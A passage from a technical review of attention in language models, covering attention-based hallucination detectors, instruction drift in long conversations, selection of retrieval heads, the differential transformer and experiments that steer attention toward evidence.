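| Layer 28, marked stretches | 91.4 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 87.1 | 66.1 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Layer 28, eight-token windows | 97.3 | 57.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

The detector transfers between tasks fairly well with marked stretches. But someone has to find the errors before marking them, so the eight-token windows are more realistic. On those windows, Lookback Lens transfers better than the layer-28 classifier, but its score of 66 is still poor.

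Using a detector on another model takes an extra step when the two models have different numbers of heads. Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 and the 7B model has 1,024, so Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear map from one set of ratios to the other. The 7B detector then scored 80.6 on the larger model's question answering, compared with 93.3 for a detector trained on the larger model. *LEMON* (2026) uses attention maps to monitor new models without retraining.

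The useful signal was spread over many heads. A detector trained on questions and tested on summaries scored 71.2 with the ten heads that had the largest coefficients, 82.8 with the top 100 and 85.3 with all of them. In some heads, more attention to the context went with supported text, while in others more attention to the model's own words did. The 100 heads with the most positive coefficients scored only 75.4 on their own, and the 100 with the most negative scored 74.4. A plain average would partly cancel these opposite signals, whereas a classifier can use both.

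Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as context, so a model that copies a rival statement may attend to the context as much as one that copies the evidence. It therefore doesn't measure distraction in the sense used here, but it works without knowing where the evidence is. Other detectors use shifts in attention to flag instructions planted in a document.

### Instructions in long conversations

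Attention to instructions can also fade during a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), chatbots based on models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to attention decaying over long exchanges.

*When Attention Closes* (Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measures the decay with the Goal Accessibility Ratio, which tracks attention from the tokens a model generates to the tokens that define its task. When the researchers cut off this attention in Mistral, the model's recall in a 20-fact test fell from nearly perfect to 11 percent. The model also broke the rules of its assigned persona more often than under pressure from a hostile user.

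Other models kept following their instructions when almost no attention reached the instruction tokens. Information about the instructions can survive in the representations of later tokens. If a model is told to answer in French, for example, its earlier French replies may be enough to keep it doing so. The ratio would then be close to zero even though the model was still following its instructions.

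Dongre and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations to predict whether a model would recall the facts in a given conversation, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.99. But some models failed even though their representations still contained information about the goal. Measuring attention to the instructions is therefore more informative when the researcher also checks what the later tokens contain.

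*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) proposes that models often work out their current goal by rereading the task in the prompt. When the experimenters controlled what certain "goal heads" read in the prompt, the model switched to a different part of a programming task. This proposal fits Mistral's collapse better than the models that carried on with almost no attention to their instructions.

### Choosing heads on separate data

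A model has so many heads that some will appear to predict errors by chance. Suppose a researcher records the weight on the evidence for 1,024 heads over 50 trials, and none of these weights is related to whether the answers are right. If the heads vary independently, the strongest correlation with correctness will still typically be about 0.46, so that head will seem to explain a fifth of the variance. In 50 new trials, that head's expected correlation would be zero.

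The researcher should therefore choose the heads on one set of trials and test them on another. Wu and colleagues tested theirs on new needles, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the 70 questions they had used to choose heads from the evaluation. But testing on new examples of the same task is not always enough. The layer-28 classifier scored above 95 on unseen eight-token windows from the task it had trained on, but below 60 on the other task.

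The choice also has to be stable. Tran and colleagues prove that if the worst selected head truly scores higher than the best excluded head by $\Delta$, then $N$ examples identify exactly the right set with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-N\Delta^2/2},$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of heads in the model. For 1,024 heads and 1,000 examples, a 95 percent guarantee requires a gap of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.01 would require about 212,000 examples. This is a worst-case bound, and much smaller samples can give nearly the same heads. Zhang and colleagues chose 64 heads from each of three separate sets of 128 questions, and any two of the choices shared at least 50.

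Changing the detection method makes more difference. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), the sets of retrieval heads found by two methods overlapped by only 22 percent in Qwen and 47 percent in OLMo. The effect under study had the same direction with either set, so a conclusion can hold even when the methods select different heads.

Selected heads often carry over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues took heads they had selected using chat histories and used them to check claims about books. These heads found more of the relevant chapters than the other search methods they tested. On LongMemEval at 128,000 tokens, heads chosen at 32,000 tokens found 85.2 percent of relevant passages, compared with 85.6 percent for heads chosen at 128,000. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads for reading text in images were also among the top 20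 for copying ordinary text. But *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the heads that recognise a task stay largely the same across datasets, while the heads that learn it from examples vary considerably.

Two sets of heads can overlap heavily and still give different results. *HeadMem* (2026) repeated its selection of 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B with three other datasets, and each new selection shared 11 heads with the original. The two selections that used question answering beat a keyword search by 4 to 8 points. The third used only synthetic tests, such as needle tests with several needles, and its score fell to 27.2 at 32,000 tokens and 19.0 at 128,000. This selection lacked both of the original heads from layer 2, while the other two each kept at least one. A few missing heads may matter more than the 11 shared ones, so researchers should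 test a set of heads on a new task before reusing it there.

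## Does an architecture built to cancel attention noise get distracted less?

Ye and colleagues' differential model is much better than their standard transformer at finding one fact among several similar ones. They attribute this to the cancelling of attention noise, but researchers who trained their own copies found signs that something else may be responsible. Differential attention also makes noise harder to measure, because it can give tokens negative weights. The weights on irrelevant text can therefore add up to almost zero even when each is large in magnitude.

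### Subtracting one attention map from another

A differential head has two queries and two keys for each token instead of one. It computes two sets of attention scores and applies softmax to each set, which gives two attention maps. It then subtracts a multiple of the second map from the first and uses the result to weigh the values:

$$a_j = a^{(1)}_j - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_j$$

The model learns the factor $\lambda$ during training, and all heads in a layer share it. It starts at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the deepest ones. Ye and colleagues compare the design to a differential amplifier, which outputs the difference between two signals so that noise common to both disappears.

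In this made-up example, $\lambda$ is 0.8.

| Part of the context | First map | Second map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Evidence | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The evidence keeps most of its weight because the second map gives it almost none, while the irrelevant text loses nearly all of its weight because both maps attend to it. However, the model is trained only to predict text, not to detect noise with the second map, so it can use that map for anything that improves its predictions.

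The differences add up to $1-\lambda$ instead of 1. To keep the output from becoming too small, each head rescales its output vector to a standard size and then multiplies it by a constant. This per-head normalisation doesn't change the attention weights. When Ye and colleagues tested models with 1.4 billion parameters, the differential model needed this normalisation to outperform the standard one. Its validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of its training, was 3.062 with the normalisation and 3.122 without it, compared with 3.087 for the standard model.

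### Finding one fact among several

The main test hid one to six of the magic-number needles in contexts of about 4,000 tokens. The models had to look up one city when there was one needle and two cities when there were more.

| Needles | Standard model | Differential model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

When the number of needles rose from two to six, the standard model's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points and the differential model's fell by 7. The extra needles are about other cities and don't change the right answer, so these drops count as distraction under the behavioural definition. With 50 samples at each of five depths, the gap between the two models at six needles is far too large to be chance.

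Ye and colleagues then trained both models further to handle 64,000 tokens, and tested them with eight needles and one city to look up. The standard model's accuracy declined as the context grew, while the differential model's stayed stable. The gap reached 76 percent at 64,000 tokens when the answer was a quarter of the way into the context.

They also tested whether the models made things up when the input contained the correct facts. GPT-4o judged whether each output was accurate by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives the share of accurate outputs among 100 samples per dataset.

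| Dataset | Task | Standard model | Differential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summary | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CNN/DM | Summary | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| MultiNews | Summary | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qasper | Questions | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| HotpotQA | Questions | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2WikiMQA | Questions | 0.29 | 0.36 |

With 100 samples, a gap has to be about 14 points to rule out chance, and only the gap on MultiNews is that large. The average gap over all six datasets is more reliable, at 11 points with a margin of error of about 5. But the amount of irrelevant text stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that distraction caused the errors. Ye and colleagues say only that better focus is a possible reason for the improvement.

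The differential model also predicts text better in general. According to curves fitted by Ye and colleagues, a differential model needs about 62 percent as many parameters as a standard one to predict text equally well. Their 2.8-billion-parameter differential model should therefore be compared with a standard model of about 4.5 billion parameters as well as one of its own size. If the larger standard model also scored 0.85 with six needles, the differential model's advantage would come from general ability rather than a special resistance to distraction.

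### The case for noise cancelling

A softmax head can bring the weight on irrelevant text close to zero only by scoring the evidence far above everything else. Ye and colleagues attribute attention noise to this property in their conference slides, because widely spread scores make training unstable. Subtracting one attention map from another can cancel the weight on irrelevant text without such a wide spread. In a sample of 400,000 tokens, the largest attention score was 318 in the standard model and 38.8 in the differential one.

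The possible gain is easy to calculate. If the second map puts almost nothing on the evidence, the evidence keeps its weight $a$ from the first map while the total shrinks to $1-\lambda$. Its share of the total rises to

$$\frac{a}{1-\lambda},$$

which is five times $a$ when $\lambda$ is 0.8. Evidence with a margin of 6 over 32,000 other tokens would go from about 1 percent of the weight to 6 percent. But the factor of five doesn't grow with the context, so dilution still wins eventually unless $\lambda$ approaches 1.

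Subtraction alone can't explain the attention figures Ye and colleagues report either. When the answer is in the middle of the context, answer attention is 0.03 in the standard model and 0.31 in the differential one. If $\lambda$ stayed near 0.8, the first map must put at least 0.06 on the answer before subtraction. The differential model therefore seems to have learned a better first map too.

*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) gives more direct evidence of cancelling, from a 0.4-billion-parameter differential model trained for the study. The model's two attention maps were very similar overall, but less so on the 5 percent of tokens with the most attention. Subtracting one map from the other therefore cancels more of the weight on ordinary tokens than on important ones.

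Some models learn to subtract without being built for it. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of ordinary heads whose outputs oppose each other, so each pair acts like one differential head. This suggests that subtraction is useful, at least for speech recognition.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) argues that noise cancelling compounds with depth, because later layers can remove noise that survived earlier ones. It also notes that if a small change to the input raises a token's weight in the first map and lowers it in the second, subtraction adds the two changes together. A single differential layer can therefore be more fragile than a standard one, even if a deep stack of differential layers is more robust.

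The validation loss fits the noise account less well. Ye and colleagues measured the loss separately on tokens that complete a phrase from earlier in the context and on all other tokens. Differential attention lowered the loss by 0.018, or 2.0 percent, on the repeated phrases and by 0.025, or 0.8 percent, on the rest. The percentage gain is larger on repeated phrases, but the gain on the other tokens shows that the benefit isn't limited to retrieving things from the context.

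### Negative weights instead of zeros

Subtraction seems to do more than remove noise, which should leave most attention weights near zero. Kong and colleagues found that, except in the lowest layers, their differential model had fewer weights near zero than a standard model. Its attention was also spread over more tokens, and a substantial share of the weights were negative.

They also compared each weight with the corresponding weight in a standard model. The match was much closer when they ignored the signs of the differential weights. The differential model apparently attends to many of the same tokens as the standard one but subtracts the values of some of them instead of adding them.

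Negative weights could help with distractors. In sentences like "John and Mary went to a shop, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", and the differential model gave "John" a negative weight. In the secret-code task, a head could likewise put a weight of 0.5 on the right code and −0.3 on the wrong one, which would push the output away from the wrong code, whereas a standard head can at best ignore it.

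Kong and colleagues credit two other factors. The differential model's heads were less alike than those of a standard model, and giving a standard model fewer, wider heads did not have the same effect. The differential model was also easier to train, but it lost most of this advantage when they fixed $\lambda$ instead of letting the model learn it.

The weakness of this account is that the differential model Kong and colleagues trained may not have the resistance to distraction they want to explain. They trained on about 30 billion tokens, compared with 350 billion for the models in the needle tests of Ye and colleagues. Their differential model averaged 42.9 percent on 11 short benchmarks, and their standard model averaged 42.4 percent. They report no needle tests for either model.

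### Measuring noise with negative weights

In the example with $\lambda = 0.8$, the irrelevant text had a total weight of 0.01. Suppose that text consists of two tokens with weights of +0.10 and −0.09. Their absolute values sum to 0.19, which is more than the weight on the evidence. The measured attention noise then depends on how the researcher normalises the weights.

| Normalisation | Answer attention | Attention noise |
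|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Take absolute values, then divide by their sum | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Set negative weights to zero, then divide by the sum | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Subtract the smallest weight from all, then divide by the sum | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The same head appears to have almost no attention noise in the second row, but in the third, noise appears to make up half of its attention. For a standard head, the first four methods all give the same result. A comparison between the two architectures therefore means little unless the researcher states the method.

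Neither the signed sum nor the absolute sum is always right. If the two irrelevant tokens have identical values, they nearly cancel and contribute only 0.01 times the size of one value to the output. If their values are perpendicular, they contribute 0.13, and if the values are exact opposites, 0.19. The evidence contributes 0.17. Reporting positive and negative weights separately would be more informative, especially for distractors, where a negative weight may be useful.

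Ye and colleagues must have rescaled the differential model's attention weights, because the weights add up to 1 in their opening figure. If they divided by the signed sum, the noise value of 0.02 could come from large positive and negative weights that mostly cancel out. If they used absolute values, the irrelevant text received almost no weight, and their model behaves very differently from the copy that Kong and colleagues trained.

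Subtracting the smallest weight is especially misleading in long contexts. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, use this method to measure how widely attention is spread. If the evidence in a 1,000-token context has a weight of 0.20, one token has −0.05 and all the others have zero, the method raises each zero to 0.05. After rescaling, the evidence has only 0.5 percent of the total weight. Kobyzev and colleagues found that differential attention was more spread out than standard attention, but their method would tend to give this result for any head with negative weights. Kong and colleagues used absolute values, so their similar finding doesn't have this problem.

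### Adding the subtraction to a finished model

Kong and colleagues also developed DEX, a way to add something like differential attention to a model that someone has already trained. DEX keeps the softmax weights and changes the head's output $o$ to

$$o' = o - \lambda f(o),$$

where $f$ is a learned linear function. They applied it to half of the heads, choosing those with the most widely spread attention, and trained on 887 million tokens.

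On a test with eight needles, DEX raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 66.9 to 78.3 percent. The only comparison on this test was with the original model, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

They also report that answer attention rose from 0.06 to 0.19, but this rise is estimated rather than read from the attention weights. Because DEX acts after the softmax, they estimated which weights on the original values would have produced the new output. Many sets of weights would fit, because a value in this model has 128 numbers, so 4,000 tokens give 4,000 unknown weights and only 128 equations. Their method picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which may not match how the model uses the tokens. A second method gave similar estimates, but it also worked backwards from the output.

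DEX raised the same model's average on the 11 short benchmarks by 4.0 points. More than half of this gain came from WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the score rose from 37.5 to 63.5 percent. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the ability to treat wrong candidates as negatively relevant. A simpler explanation is that DEX may just have switched the model from one answer to the other. WSC questions have two possible answers, so if always giving one answer scores 63.5 percent, always giving the other scores 36.5 percent, which is exactly what several of the comparison models scored.

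### Can a model remove too much noise?

Kobyzev and colleagues argue that differential attention cancels too much. By attention noise they mostly mean attention to punctuation and special tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token. In their smaller differential model, an average of 41 percent of heads gave that token a negative weight. They worry that this discards something useful, since the token normally serves as an attention sink.

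Their Integral Transformer computes several sets of scores from short queries and keys, averages them and applies softmax once, so all weights stay positive and sum to 1. They trained three models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same data, using the new kinds of attention only in the upper half of the layers.

| Model | Average on 8 short benchmarks | Average on 16 long-context datasets |
|---|---|---|
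| Standard | 47.2 | 8.6 |
| Differential | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| Integral | 48.9 | 11.8 |

The differential model scored below the standard one on 11 of the 16 long-context datasets. The 11 include Qasper, HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MultiNews, where the differential model did better in all of Ye and colleagues' hallucination tests. But Kobyzev and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and stretched the models to about 8,000 without further training, and all three models did very badly. The results show that differential attention doesn't reliably help a model outside the lengths it was trained on.

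They are weak evidence that a moderate amount of denoising is best, because the Integral Transformer barely differs from ordinary attention. The dot products of the eight short pieces add up to the dot product of the full query and key. With eight sets of scores, the formula is therefore ordinary attention with every score divided by $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8, and a model can undo that by learning larger queries. The designs can still differ in how they encode word order if the encoding acts on each short piece separately, which could affect long contexts in particular. Varying $\lambda$ in otherwise identical models would test the claim more directly.

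Their comparison with Cog Attention, which allows negative weights without subtracting a second map, is more useful for judging the role of negative weights. At 125 million parameters, Cog Attention averaged 40.3 percent on the short benchmarks, compared with 39.8 for standard attention and 40.5 for differential attention. Negative weights alone may therefore account for most of differential attention's gain over standard attention, but differences this small could also come from randomness in training.

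Adding attention maps can work as well as subtracting them on some tasks. Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026), in *NDT*, trained small models to classify the sentiment of texts. Their best version adds two maps with positive factors, so it cannot cancel noise or produce negative weights. It classified 85.56 percent of film reviews correctly, 1.36 points more than a differential model. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the maps specialise in different aspects of the text, which could explain some of the benefit of having two. But the task hardly tests whether a model can find one fact and ignore the rest, because sentiment is usually spread over a whole review.

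*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), from Motif Technologies, tested how many heads the second map needs. It kept 48 heads in total and cut the number assigned to noise from 24 to as few as 4. The average benchmark score rose by 0.9 percent with 12 noise heads and fell by 2.0 percent with 4. A fairly small second group seems to be enough on short benchmarks. That would be expected if the group does something simple, but the tests don't show what it does.

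### The second version

Four of the original authors published *Differential Transformer V2* in January 2026, which focuses instead on how softmax limits the size of a head's output. If a standard head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ unrelated values, its output shrinks to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the size of one value, but it can't shrink to zero. The first version's per-head normalisation magnified such outputs, by about 90 times at 8,192 tokens, which made large training runs unstable.

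The new version drops the normalisation and computes a separate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for every token and head. A head with nothing to contribute can bring its output close to zero by making its two maps nearly equal and setting $\lambda$ close to 1, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

This makes normalising the weights even harder. Their sum, $1-\lambda$, now varies between tokens and heads. When $\lambda$ is 0.99, dividing by the sum multiplies every weight by 100, so heads that contribute almost nothing could dominate an average over heads.

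In training runs of up to trillions of tokens, the new version's loss after a trillion tokens was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than a standard transformer's, with fewer sudden jumps during training. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) did not report answer attention or attention noise, and they left long-context tests for later. They promised a more formal report once the experiments were complete. The published results support using the new version to train models more efficiently, but they don't show whether it reduces distraction.

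### Combining subtraction with a threshold

Huang and colleagues apply their length-dependent threshold to two attention maps and subtract one from the other. They prove that the expected number of irrelevant tokens above the threshold in both maps approaches zero as the context grows.

They present this as an advantage, but it fits poorly with the idea of noise cancelling. Subtraction can cancel the weight on an irrelevant token only if that token has weight in both maps. The proof assumes that the noise in the two maps is independent, in which case the threshold removes nearly all of it and the subtraction removes almost none. Huang and colleagues note that cancelling would matter more if the noise were correlated.

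The experiments used models with 162 million parameters. When the models had to retrieve one number from 4,000 tokens, the threshold model with subtraction succeeded in 15 of 100 trials and the softmax model in 6. The threshold model's accuracy was 82 percent with two numbers and 20 percent with four, while the softmax model's was 0 percent in both cases. It is strange that the threshold model did so much better with two numbers than with one, and the results probably depend heavily on the format of the test.

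These retrieval tests include neither plain differential attention nor a threshold model without subtraction, so they can't show whether the threshold or the subtraction helped. On four long-document tasks, the threshold models with and without subtraction each did better on two. Plain differential attention beat softmax on three of the four tasks, although its validation loss was higher (3.194 against 3.120). By contrast, Ye and colleagues found that differential attention had the lower loss in larger models.

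### Telling the explanations apart

Separating the explanations would require recording attention and accuracy on the same trials for both architectures. If lower noise explains the better retrieval, a standard and a differential model should make mistakes about equally often on trials where the two models have the same answer attention and the same attention noise. If the differential model still made fewer mistakes, negative weights, more varied heads or easier training would be better explanations.

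If the differential model put ten times as much attention on the answer but was no more accurate, the extra attention would be unnecessary for that task. This may already be true of the single-needle test, if the published attention figures come from it.

Training several designs on the same data would help isolate the cause. Cog Attention has negative weights without subtracting a second map, and the additive design has two maps but no negative weights. If Cog Attention matched differential attention with six needles, cancelling shared noise would be unnecessary. If only differential attention held up as the number of needles grew, the noise-cancelling explanation would be much stronger.

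## Does changing attention change the answer?

Raising the attention weight on the right passage can make a model answer more questions correctly. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the weights in a few chosen heads without changing the prompt. Changing the weights on other tokens or in other heads has mostly had little effect, and very strong changes can do harm.

### Why prediction isn't causation

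The correlation Liu found could come from a third factor that lowers both answer attention and accuracy. Suppose a model encodes the question badly and represents "river" too much like "lake". The retrieval heads build their queries from this representation, so they match the evidence less well and answer attention falls. Later layers use the same representation to produce the code, so accuracy falls too. Forcing attention back onto the evidence would then fix at most part of the problem.

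*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) gives some evidence that steps other than retrieval matter. It describes three stages in how models count needles: information forms at the needle tokens, retrieval heads collect it, and the answer position combines it into a count. Changing the model's internal state at the needles or at the answer position also affected the count.

The emerging answer can also influence attention. If early layers already make the wrong code the more likely answer, later heads may attend to the sentence that contains it.

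### Kinds of intervention

An intervention changes the attention or the context and observes what happens to the output.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a bias to attention scores | The weights on chosen tokens, at the expense of all others | The prompt |
| Rescaling a head's output | How much the head contributes | The weights within that head |
| Blocking attention to a span | Which tokens can read the span | The span's place in the prompt |
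| Removing the span | Everything the model computes after it | The rest of the wording |

Adding a bias $b$ to the scores of the evidence changes its total weight from $a$ to

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{b}}{a\,e^{b} + 1 - a}.$$

Setting $b = 0.92$ multiplies the weight on each evidence token by 2.5 before renormalising, which raises answer attention from 0.10 to 0.22. All other tokens lose the same fraction of their weight, so most of the gain comes from the tokens that held most of the weight, often the attention sink. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of audio language models, attention was biased towards one of six stretches of speech, and only 17 percent of the attention it gained came from the other five. The rest came in nearly equal parts from the prompt and the sink.

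The same change is possible after the softmax, by multiplying the chosen weights and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) did this for text that a user had marked as important, and reported an average accuracy gain of 22 percent for LLaMA-7B over prompting with examples. This method doesn't work with fused attention kernels, so Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes the scores, and only in heads where the keys shift noticeably when the question makes a passage relevant.

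Blocking attention between tokens shows whether information takes that route. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) used multiple-choice prompts with the answer options after the context, and stopped the option tokens from attending to the context. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5 percent, although the last token could still attend to the context directly. Much of the context's information therefore seems to reach the answer through the option tokens, and answer attention measured from the last token would miss it.

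Removing a span is the least precise of these tests because it also shortens the context and changes what every later token encodes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that removal depends on a rule for choosing which text to remove, whereas emphasising a passage tests whether the model can use it. It recommends emphasising a wrong passage as a control.

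### Raising attention on the evidence

In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer, and identified the attention heads that attended most to that document. On questions the model could answer from the relevant document alone, the top five heads put 0.27 to 0.29 of their attention on it when the model's answer was right and 0.08 to 0.11 when it was wrong.

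They then replaced the total weight $\pi$ on the relevant document with $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled the other weights so that they all still summed to 1. A $\tau$ below 1 raises the weight on the relevant document, and a $\tau$ above 1 lowers it. The table shows the accuracy when they did this to the top 20 of the model's 672 heads.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, attention unchanged | 59.0% |
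| 20 documents, attention to the relevant one raised | 91.6% |
| 20 documents, attention to the relevant one lowered | 32.0% |
| Relevant document only | 84.7% |
| 19 irrelevant documents only | 27.6% |

Lowering attention to the document reduced accuracy almost as much as deleting it. If the change had only disrupted the model in general, the two scores would be unlikely to be so close. In another check, raising attention to the relevant document in fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3 percent.

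The gain of 32.6 points is larger than the loss distraction had caused. Accuracy ended up 6.9 points above the score with the relevant document alone, where there was nothing to distract the model. About a fifth of the gain therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps because the method makes the model copy more readily from the document. Using the method also requires knowing which document holds the answer, so it gives the model information that the prompt does not.

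The strongest setting, $\tau = 0.1$, raises a weight of 0.10 to 0.79, far above the level typical of right answers. The milder $\tau = 0.6$ raises it to 0.25, close to that level. Accuracy also rose with $\tau = 0.6$, but by less than with $\tau = 0.1$.

Zhu and colleagues also trained small additions to the queries and keys that raise attention to relevant text without needing a label at test time to identify it. Accuracy rose from 59.4 to 67.1 percent. The extra attention came mainly from the attention sink, and attention to the irrelevant documents stayed level or rose slightly. So more answer attention can help even when attention noise doesn't fall.

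### Correcting for position

Earlier work had reached a similar result by correcting a bias towards certain positions. In 2023, models often missed information in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle". In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that models also gave more attention to documents at the beginning and end, even after the documents were shuffled.

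They assumed that the attention on a document is the sum of its relevance and a bias for its position. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document at each position and measured the attention it received. They subtracted this bias to estimate each document's relevance, then used the estimates to redistribute attention among the documents without changing the total.

The estimates were fairly good. With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, the relevant document ranked among the top three by corrected attention for 68 percent of questions, compared with 21 percent by raw attention and 15 percent by chance. The table shows how the redistribution affected accuracy on Natural Questions.

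| Position of the answer among 20 documents | Vicuna-7B, before | Vicuna-7B, after | Tulu-2-7B, before | Tulu-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 71.9% | 66.4% | 56.9% | 57.2% |
| 10th | 47.3% | 56.2% | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| 20th | 50.7% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

In the first row, where the answer was in the first document, accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Vicuna's bias had favoured that document, so the correction took attention away from the answer. Accuracy rose where the correction should have raised attention to the answer and fell where it should have lowered it. A general improvement in the model's output would not explain both changes.

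The practical gain for Vicuna was small, though, at 1.5 points on average. Moving the documents that received the most attention to a better position raised Vicuna's average by 6.3 points but lowered Tulu's.

### Choosing the tokens with retrieval heads

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, let the model's own retrieval heads choose which tokens to emphasise. Before each new token, their method

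1. runs part of the model and averages the attention weights of 16 query-focused retrieval heads,
2. selects the tokens that together hold 95 or 97.5 percent of this weight, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and
3. runs the full model with a bias on those tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by 2 to 2.5 before renormalising.

One test gives the model a long list of one-way connections between cities and asks for a four-step route. Every city has one outgoing connection, so the model only has to find the right line four times. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy with 16,000 tokens of context.

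| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention unchanged | 19% |
| All scores sharpened equally | 25% |
| Bias on tokens chosen by random heads | 20% |
| Bias on tokens chosen once, at the start | 23% |
| DySCO | 33% |

The random heads are the most useful control. They receive the same treatment with a bias of the same strength, but the gain almost disappears. The gain therefore evidently depends on which tokens receive the extra attention at each step.

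On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over realistic documents, the comparison with random heads is less clear. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 43.4 percent with unchanged attention, 51.2 percent with DySCO and 47.0 percent with random heads, so random heads produced nearly half of DySCO's gain. Ye, Zhang and colleagues point out that random heads also carry a weak retrieval signal. Chance could also explain a difference of this size, because the whole subset they used, up to 128,000 tokens, has only 264 questions.

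DySCO mainly counteracts dilution. In the route task, it can select about a quarter of the context, enough to include many wrong lines along with the right one. All selected tokens get the same bias, so their weights relative to each other don't change within a head. If the selection included both the river's code and a rival code, DySCO would increase attention to both.

### Rescaling heads

In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) changed how much each attention head contributes. They first removed the heads of LongChat-7B one at a time and tested whether the model could still find a number in a long list of lines. Removing some heads lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while removing others raised it by about as much. Shrinking the outputs of the harmful heads by 10 percent raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32 to 56 percent.

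They then learned one multiplier for each of the 1,024 heads from 50 synthetic examples, which raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens to 80 percent. Using a separate multiplier for every entry of each head's output raised it to 88 percent. The score on MMLU's exam questions fell only slightly, from 42.5 percent to 42.3 with the first method and 42.2 with the second.

SEAL's results are good evidence that a few heads control retrieval, which removing retrieval heads had already suggested, but weaker evidence about attention weights. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the right line and 0.3 on a wrong one, multiplying its output scales both lines' contributions by the same factor, so SEAL can help only by changing how much each head contributes relative to the others.

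Some of the gain may also have come from practice with the format. A single worked example in the prompt raised accuracy from 32 to 50 percent at nearly the same length, and two standard methods of light fine-tuning reached 80 and 86 percent. The multipliers also transferred poorly between some tasks, such as from counting words to tracking variables.

### Training against dilution

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FocuSFT*, argue that dilution harms training because the model learns from representations that contain too little of the relevant text. For each training example, they take two learning steps on a small set of temporary parameters, train the model itself with those parameters in place, and then discard them. They also let context tokens attend to later context tokens, which an ordinary language model can't do. They credit this two-way attention with removing the attention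 sink.

They tested both parts on BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning problems in long stories.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.2% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| Temporary parameters only | 82.4% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Both | 84.4% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

In one training example, the full method reduced the share of attention on the sink from 30.1 to 0.06 percent and raised the share on the context from 13.5 to 41.4 percent. But most of the accuracy gain came from the temporary parameters, and two-way attention alone lowered accuracy. The large change in attention may therefore have little to do with the gain. Pei and colleagues don't report attention for the version with only temporary parameters, which would help settle this.

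Dilution also doesn't fully explain the pattern of gains. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 37 to 67 percent on questions about the order of events, but fell from 57 to 52 percent on questions that need a single fact. Less dilution should have helped with both. The temporary parameters also learn from the response that the model is about to train on, which could change what the model learns for reasons unrelated to attention.

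### Attention to function words

The main negative result comes from *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, by Dangal and Shakya (2026). They tested the idea that function words (articles, prepositions and, in their definition, punctuation) relay information from one to the next along a sentence. If so, more attention to these words should help the model retain earlier information. They added a bias of up to 2 to the attention scores of all function words, in every head and layer of four models.

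At the strongest setting, attention to function words rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Model | Effect of the bias | Largest changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None significant | +0.33 |
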